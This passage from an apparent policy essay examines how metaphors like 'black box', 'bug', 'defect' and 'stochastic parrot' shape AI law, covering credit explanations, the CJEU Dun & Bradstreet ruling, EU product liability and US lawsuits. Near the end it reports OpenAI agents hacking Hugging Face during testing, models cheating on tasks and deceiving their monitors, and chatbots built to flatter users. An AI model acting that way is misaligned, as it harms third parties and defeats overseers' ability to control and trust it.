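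Many lenders rely on post-hoc explanations, which approximate a model's behaviour after it has made its decisions. In a note, the CFPB warned that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of these approximations, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models.

The warning matters because an approximation can match a model's decisions and still get the reasons wrong. Suppose a model refuses everyone from certain zip codes. Nearly all residents there have low incomes, and nearly everyone elsewhere earns more. A simple approximation that refuses everyone with a low income might reach the same decision for 95 applicants out of 100. The letters would give income as the reason, although the model had used addresses. Applicants would try to earn more, and nobody would ask whether the lender was shutting out a neighbourhood because of who lives there.

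Interpretability research could help a lender show that its stated reasons are the real ones. But the lender could also switch to a model simple enough for its staff to understand, and the law allows either approach.

### The Austrian phone contract

European law approaches the problem through data protection. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions a computer makes about them without human involvement. The 1995 data protection directive already contained a similar right. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what the GDPR's phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

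The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, the company sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated that her credit was very good, so the company had apparently explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

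An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The company gave CK no further information, and the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already done enough. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to hand over the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

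The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach, holding that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way the person can understand, even if the calculation is complex. Sending "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or describing every step in detail does not satisfy this duty, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. In the points system above, the lender could tell the applicant that ten more points for payment history would have got her the loan.

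A company could therefore open its black box completely and still break the law. CK has a separate right to see her data and check that it is correct, which supports the GDPR's accuracy principle.

The ruling uses the phrase "black box" only when quoting the Vienna court's questions, where it describes a proposed remedy, close to the opposite of its usual sense. The Vienna court asked whether a company could show trade secrets and other people's data only to a judge or regulator, who would check them on CK's behalf, an arrangement it called "creating the black box".

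The Court of Justice of the European Union adopted much the same arrangement without using the name. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims secrecy must give the "allegedly protected information" to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court also overrode an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. Disclosure to a regulator or court is a form of audit access, and it deals with a locked box better than publication would because competitors never see the formula.

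An earlier ruling determines who has to explain an automated decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer somebody a contract. That is sensible, because the phone operator may know only the score.

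| | US credit law | EU data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | All credit decisions, whatever the technology | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
| What the person receives | The specific main reasons | An understandable account of how the company used their data |
| Does complexity excuse the company? | No, according to the CFPB's withdrawn guidance | No |
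| Must the company reveal its formula? | No | No, and the formula alone is not enough |

Only the American officials called the model a black box, but both they and the European judges refused to accept complexity as an excuse. Both were applying laws that already required an explanation, so they probably agreed because of those laws, with little influence from the metaphor.

### Colorado and the value of records

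From 1 January 2027, a new Colorado law will require banks to tell customers when AI is used in decisions that affect them, show them all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The law also covers record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026).

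Colorado's law replaces a broader 2024 law that regulated "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, which covers more than the fully automated decisions in the GDPR. The firm noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has meanwhile adopted detailed rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection.

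An applicant can use a list of 300 data items to spot a wrong address, but she cannot learn from it which items led to the refusal. Federal law requires the lender to state the main reasons, so a Colorado applicant should get both the data and the reasons.

In CK's case, the EU court told Dun & Bradstreet in 2025 to explain how it had reached an assessment that was by then more than five years old. A company can do that only if it has kept the data and the version of the formula it used at the time. But a lender that saves a complex model and runs it again on the same data can confirm a refusal without being any closer to explaining it.

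### The Commons committee and its witnesses

A general-purpose language model lacks a credit model's limited task and known list of factors, so it is much harder to say what a "reason" for its output would be. In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed twelve challenges for policymakers in its interim report *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The sixth, the "Black Box challenge", was that some AI models "cannot explain why they produce a particular result".

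The committee discussed secrecy separately, under a heading on open-source AI, where it quoted OpenAI's decision not to publish GPT-4's size, hardware, training data or training method for reasons of competition and safety. The separation is useful because outsiders would learn a great deal from those details about how OpenAI built the model, but very little about why it gave a particular answer.

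Witnesses who discussed black boxes wanted different things. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, said it was "a counsel of despair" to suppose that future systems would inevitably be black boxes, and urged policymakers to demand more transparency. Andrew Hopkins, who ran the drug discovery company Exscientia, denied that its models were black boxes and said that scientists need to connect a prediction with the data behind it. Researchers in Birmingham pointed out that other parts of medicine are also "relatively black box". They thought explainability was desirable but should not be "an absolute requirement" for treatments that had proved safe and effective.

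The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also repeated a law firm's claim that the better an AI system performs, the less explainable it is likely to be. This is a tendency at most, so demanding an explanation does not always make AI less accurate. When a few facts about a borrower contain most of the useful information, a simple model can do about as well as a complicated one.

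Another witness, Michael Osborne of Oxford, asked how far an AI "should be able to explain itself". This wording could mislead a legislator. A chatbot asked to explain an answer writes the explanation the same way it wrote the answer, by predicting plausible text. NIST counts invented explanations as a kind of confabulation. If a law required AI to explain itself, a company could comply by supplying fluent reasons that had nothing to do with how the model arrived at its output. Regulation B avoids this problem by requiring lenders to state the factors they "actually considered".

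In May 2024 the committee published its final report, announced as *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*, the committee identified the black box as the most far-reaching challenge. Yet its answer was stronger testing of what the systems produce, which doesn't explain how they work inside. That is closer to the Birmingham researchers' position than to Shadbolt's, and also to the phrase's original sense in engineering. The metaphor apparently helped the committee rank the problem, but it was compatible with nearly any solution.

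### What researchers can see inside a model

Whether Shadbolt's demand can be met depends on what interpretability researchers can do. A language model contains a large number of artificial neurons, small units that each combine many incoming numbers into one and pass it on. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every number, but working out what the numbers mean is difficult. The standard view has been that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes individual neurons a poor basis for explaining the model.

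Suppose that view turned out to be too gloomy, and 90 percent of a model's neurons had one main job each. The box would be considerably easier to read. But it is one thing to know what the parts do and another to know why the whole produced a particular answer. If an answer depended on just 20 neurons, chosen at random, the chance that all 20 had one main job would be

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about one in eight. This is only an illustration, since the neurons behind an answer are not a random sample, and a good explanation might not need all of them. On the other hand, an answer from a large model is likely to involve far more than 20.

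Even a clear label for a neuron does not show that the neuron caused a particular output. A neuron that is active whenever a text mentions debt may have had no influence on the model's advice about a loan. Researchers can test this by changing the neuron's activity and seeing whether the advice changes. The test follows the same logic as the EU court's suggestion that companies tell people how different data would have changed their score.

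A regulator in late 2026 could therefore reasonably require a developer to investigate a serious failure inside its model and report what it found. Requiring a complete account of every answer would be premature, and the account would be useless to most of the people affected. A formula was too complex to serve as an explanation for CK, and a list of several thousand neurons would be worse. Interpretability is mainly useful to developers, auditors and courts, who could use it to check the simpler explanations that everyone else receives.

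Interpretability would not repair every failure either. Even perfect insight into DeepSeek-V3 would not supply a birthday missing from its training text. The research on neurons does not apply to many credit models, because lenders often use methods that have no neurons.

### Who stands outside the box

Some critics think the demand to open the box is a distraction. In *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that people too easily equate seeing inside a system with understanding and governing it. In *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues draw on earlier work to argue that the metaphor implies opening the box would expose what is hidden, and so diverts attention from who is outside the box and how the box came to be there. They want organisations to disclose how they use a system and its effects over time, as well as how it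 works.

CK's case supports this to some extent. She would not have learned from a formula why a phone company needed a credit assessment for a contract of 10 euros a month, or who had decided to judge her by socio-demographic data. Nor would a formula have made the Vienna authorities enforce a final judgment. As far as the ruling reveals, the obstacle was that Dun & Bradstreet did not want to disclose the calculation, not that nobody could understand it. "Equal weighting" sounds simple enough, and interpretability research would not have made the company more willing to disclose it.

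However, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues argue from a literature review and their own reflections, mainly about workplace software, and do not show that the metaphor has distracted anyone. Chopra used it to keep attention on companies, which in his sentence "let" a black-box model make decisions and remained responsible for it. The Commons committee instead wrote that AI models "cannot explain" their results, which leaves the companies out. Both used the same metaphor, so the difference lies in the grammar, much as in Petersen and Almor's experiment on Dr. A.I.

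Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues write "closed-box" to avoid suggesting that "black" means undesirable. That may be a good reason to change the word, but "closed-box" suggests opening the box just as much as "black box" does.

Inspection also has an advantage that the critics' broader questions cannot replace, which is that it can reveal faults that tests miss. Suppose a credit model wrongly refuses everyone with a certain combination of circumstances, which occurs in one application in 50,000. The probability that a test on 10,000 randomly chosen applications includes no such case is

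(1 − 1/50,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

The test would miss the fault about four times out of five, but an auditor who could read the model's rules might find it in an afternoon. This advantage is greatest for models that people can read and shrinks as models become more complex, although better interpretability methods could restore some of it.

An auditor must also check that they are inspecting the right system. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation described a calculation that gave CK a good score, while the phone company acted on a bad one. The expert in Vienna proposed requiring Dun & Bradstreet to provide both the formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, all calculated by the same rule. Anyone who applied the formula to the same people's data and got different scores would know that the company had disclosed a formula it did not use. European regulators can already demand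 such evidence, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets them obtain all the information they need for their work, including other people's data that CK might not be allowed to see.

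## "Bugs", defects and the duty to report and repair

Critics say that "bug", like "hallucination", hides who is to blame for a computer failure. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1988) urged his colleagues to say "error" instead of "bug", because the programmer made the error. He thought it dishonest to picture a bug that "maliciously sneaked in while the programmer was not looking". He also expected the new word to raise standards, since people call a program with one bug almost correct, whereas a program with an error is wrong.

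Dijkstra gave no evidence that saying "error" instead of "bug" changes how anyone works, and his preferred remedy doesn't follow from the change of word. He wanted programmers to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, because tests can reveal bugs but cannot show that none are left. Someone who says "error" could just as easily respond with more tests. He said the case against relying on tests was already two decades old, so he probably chose the word to suit a remedy he already favoured.

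His advice is also hard to apply to a language model. A proof requires an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has one for "answer questions about people truthfully". It also isn't obvious who made the error when DeepSeek-V3 got Kalai's birthday wrong, since no programmer typed the date. Any blame belongs to the company that released the model without training it to say when it doesn't know.

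### What a patch can fix

Most people imagine a bug as a fault that an engineer can locate, reproduce and patch. Suppose a hospital program calculates patients' ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. Patients who have not yet had their birthday that year appear a year too old, and the error recurs each time the program calculates their age. An engineer finds the line, adds a check of the month and day, and tests it on a few dates. The update then fixes the fault for everyone who installs it.

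When a language model makes a false accusation, there is no single faulty line of code to correct. The version of Google's Gemma that generated a false accusation against Senator Blackburn is small for a language model, but it has a billion parameters. Training adjusts them together, and a single parameter can contribute to answers on many unrelated subjects.

The answer can also change from one attempt to the next, which makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 2 percent of its answers to a certain question. The developer retrains it, asks the question 50 times and sees no dangerous answer. If the retraining had achieved nothing, the probability of this result would still be

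0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or more than one in three. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 150 clean answers to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen below 2 percent. Those answers would cover only one way of asking the question.

Retraining can also cause a new fault elsewhere. In a letter to AI companies, a group of US attorneys general (2025) gave the example of developers training a model on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, to improve its answers. If developers give the ratings too much weight, the model may start to flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger.

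These differences are a matter of degree. Ordinary programs also have intermittent faults, and repairing them can break something else. Developers can patch some AI faults by adding a filter or reversing a bad update. The word "bug" is most misleading when a developer announces a fix, because listeners may assume that the fault cannot return when someone asks a slightly different question.

### Reporting a flaw before anyone can explain it

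Software companies have long relied on outsiders to find security holes. Some pay a reward, known as a bug bounty. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing. Incident databases collect cases where something has already gone wrong, so that others can learn from them.

Much of this could work for AI, because people can report a fault without knowing its cause. But a report on a language model would need more detail than one on the hospital program. It should give the exact question, the version of the model, the number of attempts, and how many of them produced the fault.

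Secrecy is harder to justify for a chatbot's false statements than for security holes. Publishing a security hole before the fix is ready helps attackers, but if a chatbot is calling an innocent man a murderer, silence protects the company more than it protects him. Fixes are also distributed differently. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for everyone at once, while Google could not change the copies of Gemma that developers had already built into their own applications.

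The EU has made part of the security model compulsory. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, a company that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains that a full notification must follow within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month.

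These duties would rarely apply to a false statement. When ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had killed his sons, nobody was exploiting a vulnerability and no security had failed. The duties would fit better if an attacker tricked a chatbot app into revealing other users' messages. Even then, the 14-day deadline assumes the company will find a fix or a mitigation. A filter might count as a mitigation even if the model's underlying tendency stayed the same.

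### When a failure is a "defect"

A bug report leads at best to a repair, which doesn't help someone the product has already injured. That person's claim falls under product liability law, where the term for the failure is "defect". Like "defamation", "defect" is a legal category more than a metaphor.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It keeps the rule that a manufacturer must compensate people for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The main change for AI is that software now counts as a product, whether installed or used over the internet, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. The directive will cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a day earlier than its first published wording implied (Official Journal of the European Union, *Corrigendum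 to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026).

Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public can rightly expect or than the law requires, and nobody has to find a broken part. A model could therefore be defective even though its training worked exactly as designed, the case that "bug" describes worst. The directive also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

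Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a claimant only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The court must then presume it unless the company proves otherwise. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. Courts must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use, or if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence.

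Under the directive, a company cannot make an unsafe product safe by listing its side effects, so warnings provide less protection than they gave OpenAI in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*. However, a company is not liable if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. The maker of a chatbot that invents medical advice would struggle to use this defence, since a Google vice president told the Senate it was well known that language models hallucinate.

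The directive has large gaps, however. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, and the list does not include damage to reputation. Holmen would probably need a diagnosis of psychological harm to claim anything. A patient whose doctor gave the wrong treatment because of a false summary would have a much better case.

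Even that patient might face an objection, because the directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from its definition of a product. A chatbot that writes the wrong dose resembles both software that miscalculates a dose, which is clearly a product, and a book that misprints one, which is not. The directive's remark that software can cause damage "through its execution" favours the patient, because the chatbot composes the answer by running, but courts will have to settle the point. Whether they call the answer "information" or the output of a "product" could decide whether the patient gets any money under the directive, so these names matter for their legal consequences, whatever images they bring to mind.

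Although "defect" suggests compensation, the directive also encourages repair. A company is usually not liable for a defect that arose after the sale, but it can be liable if the defect came from its own update or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company can also release a better version without that alone proving the old one was defective.

Some updates make a product legally new. Older products generally stay under the old rules, but according to Product Law Perspective (2026), a substantial modification or update can bring them under the directive. A chatbot released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after heavy retraining.

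Member states also have to write the directive into national law, and not all are ready. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, five days before the deadline. Austrian claimants may have to wait, because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law.

### Toy cars and phone chargers

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) introduced a similar bill in September 2025. Parents can sue the maker of a "defective toy car" that injures a child, and Hawley asked why AI should be treated differently, according to MLex's *US Senators Hawley, Durbin introduce bill to classify AI systems as products* (2025). He openly linked the comparison to a remedy, which is better evidence that the metaphor shaped the policy than a passing mention would be.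 But the bill's findings also refer to teenagers who died after using chatbots, and those deaths would have been a reason to let families sue even without the comparison.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would define an AI system's design to include the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors". Victims could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident, without proof of a specific fault. Unlike the EU directive, the bill covers financial and reputational injury, so someone in Holmen's position could sue.

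Someone claiming a design defect would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Blackburn made this kind of argument when she compared Gemma with Google's Gemini. It could help her under the AI LEAD Act, although Google would reply that a small model for phones cannot reasonably copy a large one. The argument would help less in Europe because, under the directive, a better product does not by itself make another one defective.

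The bill is less clear about when a claimant needs this proof. It makes developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, however careful they were. Its rule on alternative designs refers to the section on carelessness but also mentions unreasonably dangerous products, so a company would argue that the rule applies to both kinds of claim. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed the bill as "Introduced" in late August 2026.

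| | Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | EU liability directive | AI LEAD Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the failure | Vulnerability or severe incident | Defect | Defect |
| Harm covered | Threats to a product's security | Injury, damage to property, loss of private data | Also financial loss and damage to reputation |
| Does someone have to identify the fault? | Not for the first warning | Not if proof is too difficult and a defect is likely | Not always; a court may infer a defect |
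| Main remedy | Report to the authorities | Compensation | Compensation, court orders and penalties |

Compensation and repair are also connected in practice. Durbin said that letting victims sue would make companies build their products "with safety in mind", according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. A security hole can be both a vulnerability that a company must report and a defect for which it must pay, because poor cybersecurity can make a product defective under the EU directive.

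European politicians have used comparisons much like Hawley's. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive and then withdrew it, and in October 2026 members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to revive such rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison does little to show that Europe needs another law, because the product liability directive already covers exploding chargers and will soon cover AI that injures people. The directive does not cover discrimination or financial loss, but the charger comparison fits those harms much less well.

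A better reason for new rules is harm during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) have raised the question of who pays if a system causes damage before its release. A company is not liable under the directive if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

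### "Delusional outputs"

If the name of a failure determined the remedy, a clinical word should lead to different demands from "bug" or "defect". The attorneys general's letter of 9 December 2025 is a good test because it complained to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix 'Delusion' Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) reports 42 signatories.

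In medicine, a delusion is a false belief that a patient holds firmly despite evidence against it. The letter defines delusional output more broadly, without requiring any belief, as output that is "either false or likely to mislead the user". This includes output in which the chatbot presents itself as human. The letter's definition is close to NIST's definition of confabulation.

The letter's 16 demands come mostly from product safety, software security and corporate management. The attorneys general wanted companies to test models before release, display a permanent on-screen warning, submit to independent audits and publish a log of incidents. They suggested a response within 24 hours to high-risk outputs. They also wanted companies to name the executives responsible, separate safety decisions from revenue decisions, and notify users who had seen harmful outputs. If a company could not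 stop dangerous outputs, the attorneys general wanted it to recall the product, and the letter cites a recall checklist from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US agency that oversees products such as toys.

We could replace "delusional" with "false or misleading" throughout the letter and every demand would make as much sense. The letter could also cite the same laws, which require companies to warn users of risks, forbid defective products and deceptive practices, and protect children's privacy online. The most clinical demand is that companies decide when to report conversations about self-harm, drugs or violence to mental health professionals, the police or parents, and it concerns the user's state, not the model's.

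The choice of word is understandable because several of the cases involved people whose delusions a chatbot had encouraged. But it puts getting a birthday wrong in the same category as assuring a psychotic person that he is sane, which makes some demands hard to apply. A company that could reliably recognise a harmful output would do better to block it than to notify the user afterwards, so notices would help mainly with faults discovered later. Recalls are also limited, because a company cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, as with Gemma.

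### How the states describe OpenAI's failures

Some of the attorneys general later went to court. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, treating ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) mentions civil penalties and court orders as remedies, including an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. "Defect" suggests compensation when an injured person sues, but a state can use the same word to seek penalties and changes in business practices.

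Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, describing the failures mainly as the company's choices. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and talk to it for longer. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said, "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans" (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

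At least four of the eight attorneys general, those of Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia, had signed the letter about delusional outputs. In reports of their lawsuits, the users have the delusions and ChatGPT allegedly reinforces them. The states still rely on the kind of consumer protection laws that the letter had threatened to use. They seek penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT.

The states' experience with social media explains this approach better than any name for the failure. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* describes a consumer protection "playbook" that had already worked against Meta. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Some of the states go well beyond that approach by asking to restrict the development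 of self-improving AI unless a developer can demonstrate that the AI is aligned with human values. Nobody would expect this request from the labels "overly agreeable" or "misleading".

OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its parental controls and other safeguards. Google had defended Gemma in much the same way.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a different kind of failure. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," Attorney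 General Rob Bonta said (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Dijkstra had similarly objected that the word "bug" shifts blame away from the programmer.

Yet the complaint also describes the models in very human terms. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a passage in which they "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. This language supports the case against the company rather than shifting blame to the machines, because the worse the models behave, the more reckless it looks to have tested them without proper controls.

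California argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a legal category for interference with rights that a community shares. The usual remedy is to make the defendant stop, and California wants a court to order this. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay up to 2,500 dollars for each violation of the state's unfair competition law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that each of the two defendants would owe this amount separately. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents as one violation, the total would be

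80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people whom OpenAI misled. Otherwise the orders would matter far more than the penalties.

The suit also shows the limits of a duty to report. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to the complaint, and it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Under a rule like the EU's, the 24 hours begin when a company becomes aware of the incident. A company that monitors its agents badly therefore has less to report, so a reporting duty needs a monitoring duty alongside it.

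Other states had already made a different demand after the same attack. In August 2026, 15 attorneys general led by Bird asked OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Within a year, Bird had asked for audits and recalls over "delusional outputs", a halt over "hacking", and penalties and damages over ChatGPT's design. The failures and the legal means available to her changed along with the wording, and they explain the different demands more simply than the wording does.

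OpenAI calls the problem "misaligned model activity". It says it has isolated its tests more strictly, restricted internet access and added monitoring. Part of the failure was a bug in the ordinary sense, because the agents got into Hugging Face's servers through a previously unknown vulnerability, which engineers can patch once they know about it. But a patch would not stop the agents from looking for another.

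## "Stochastic parrots" in policy debate

People who demand a patch or sue over a defect assume that the company could have built a safer product. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), who coined "stochastic parrot", asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether anyone should keep building larger language models at all. The paper appeared twenty months before ChatGPT's release. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", had led Google's ethical AI team. Both left the company during the dispute over the paper, and that dispute helped make its title famous.

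### The argument behind the phrase

In 2019 Google's BERT model had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. By 2021 Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters, about 4,600 times as many, and 745 gigabytes of text. Bender and colleagues asked what harm this growth caused and who bore it. They cited an estimate that training one BERT model took about as much energy as a flight across America. Developing a translation model, including an automated search through many designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly 57 times what an average person causes in a year.

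Bender and colleagues also argued that a bigger collection of text is not necessarily more representative. GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of American Reddit users were men. Another collection excluded every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly sexual ones. This filter would also have removed some pages by and for gay and transgender people. Once a collection is too large for anyone to describe, nobody can trace the faults it causes. They called this problem "documentation debt".

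"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" introduces the parrot only after this. Readers imagine a writer who believes something and wants to communicate it. The paper argues that a model trained only on text has no such intention, so readers supply the meaning themselves. It calls such a model a stochastic parrot, which it describes as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Its main concern is text for which nobody is accountable. In one of its examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

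The remedies in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" are mostly advice to researchers. Before starting, researchers should estimate how much energy and money a project will use. They should choose what goes into a dataset instead of scraping whatever is easy to get, and collect no more than they can afford to document. Before building a model, a team should imagine that the project has failed, work out why, and consult the people it could hurt. It should also ask whether it needs a larger model. The paper offers little on regulation beyond the question of whether effective policies exist.

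Most of the recommendations in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" do not depend on the metaphor. Even if a model understood every word it produced, training it would still use electricity and its data could still be biased. The claim that models lack understanding matters more to the paper's warning against machines that mimic people, and to its complaint that researchers mistake high test scores for progress towards understanding. The paper also recommends documentation two sections before it introduces the metaphor. The metaphor gave the argument a memorable name, but it probably did not produce the recommendations.

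### What people hear in "parrot"

Someone who has not read the paper will think of a parrot repeating what it hears, so the phrase can suggest that models copy their training text and that authors deserve payment. It can also suggest that models cannot do much, which makes regulation seem less urgent, or that nobody should rely on them unchecked, which calls for human review. It does not suggest that models have high energy costs. According to the Institute for Law & AI's atlas of analogies, "stochastic parrot" and "autocomplete on steroids" draw policymakers' attention to bias, mimicry, missing understanding and fundamental limits. Of these, only bias matches the paper's findings about training data.

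*Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright* (Brando, 2025), a briefing requested by the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, used "stochastic parroting" for output that reproduces training data with "near-verbatim similarity under the guise of novelty". Brando compared a model to a rubber sheet on which every training example pulls a little. Where examples cluster, a few can dominate the sheet's shape, and the model may then produce a near copy. He recommended audits, ways to trace outputs to their sources, and a rethink of how authors are paid.

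Bender and colleagues, by contrast, used "parrot" for a system that can produce a sentence nobody has written before without meaning anything by it. They also discussed models that reveal memorised text, but as a separate risk that does not depend on readers mistaking the output for meaningful speech. A legislator who learned the phrase from Brando could conclude that a model stops parroting as soon as it writes something original.

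The phrase may not help lawyers much either. In Bristows' *Generative AI in context of copyright*, a lawyer commenting on the briefing complained about having to look up such expressions. The lawyer also doubted that copyright law could justify paying authors for their "statistical" influence on a model, since imitating an artist's style may not be infringement.

### The argument without the phrase

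Bender testified before two subcommittees of the House Science Committee on 18 October 2023, alongside witnesses from NIST, Scale AI and a think tank (House Science Committee, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, 2023). She did not use the phrase "stochastic parrots" there. *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023) compares ChatGPT to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to questions. Players soon learn to ask only yes-or-no questions, because otherwise the answers make no sense. She argued that ChatGPT users likewise shape their prompts so that they can read the output as an answer.

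She asked for openness about training data and about when people are dealing with automation. She wanted a named person or organisation to be accountable for every output, help for people harmed by automated systems, and public money for research on technology's effects on society. These demands overlap with the 2021 paper, even though the metaphor had changed from a parrot to a toy. The committee's chairman was already sceptical of strict rules. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, Lucas (2023) urged "caution to anyone who would move forward too quickly" with them.

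McQuillan (2023) told a House of Lords committee, in *Written evidence submitted by The Department of Computing, Goldsmiths, University of London*, that language models are built to produce plausible text and have no mechanism for checking facts. He thought the "bubble" might well burst within three years and was certain that the models would not lead to human-level AI in that time. He wanted people affected by AI to help regulate it through local "councils on AI". The committee, by contrast, predicted "epoch-defining changes comparable to the invention of the internet" in its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (House of Lords, 2024).

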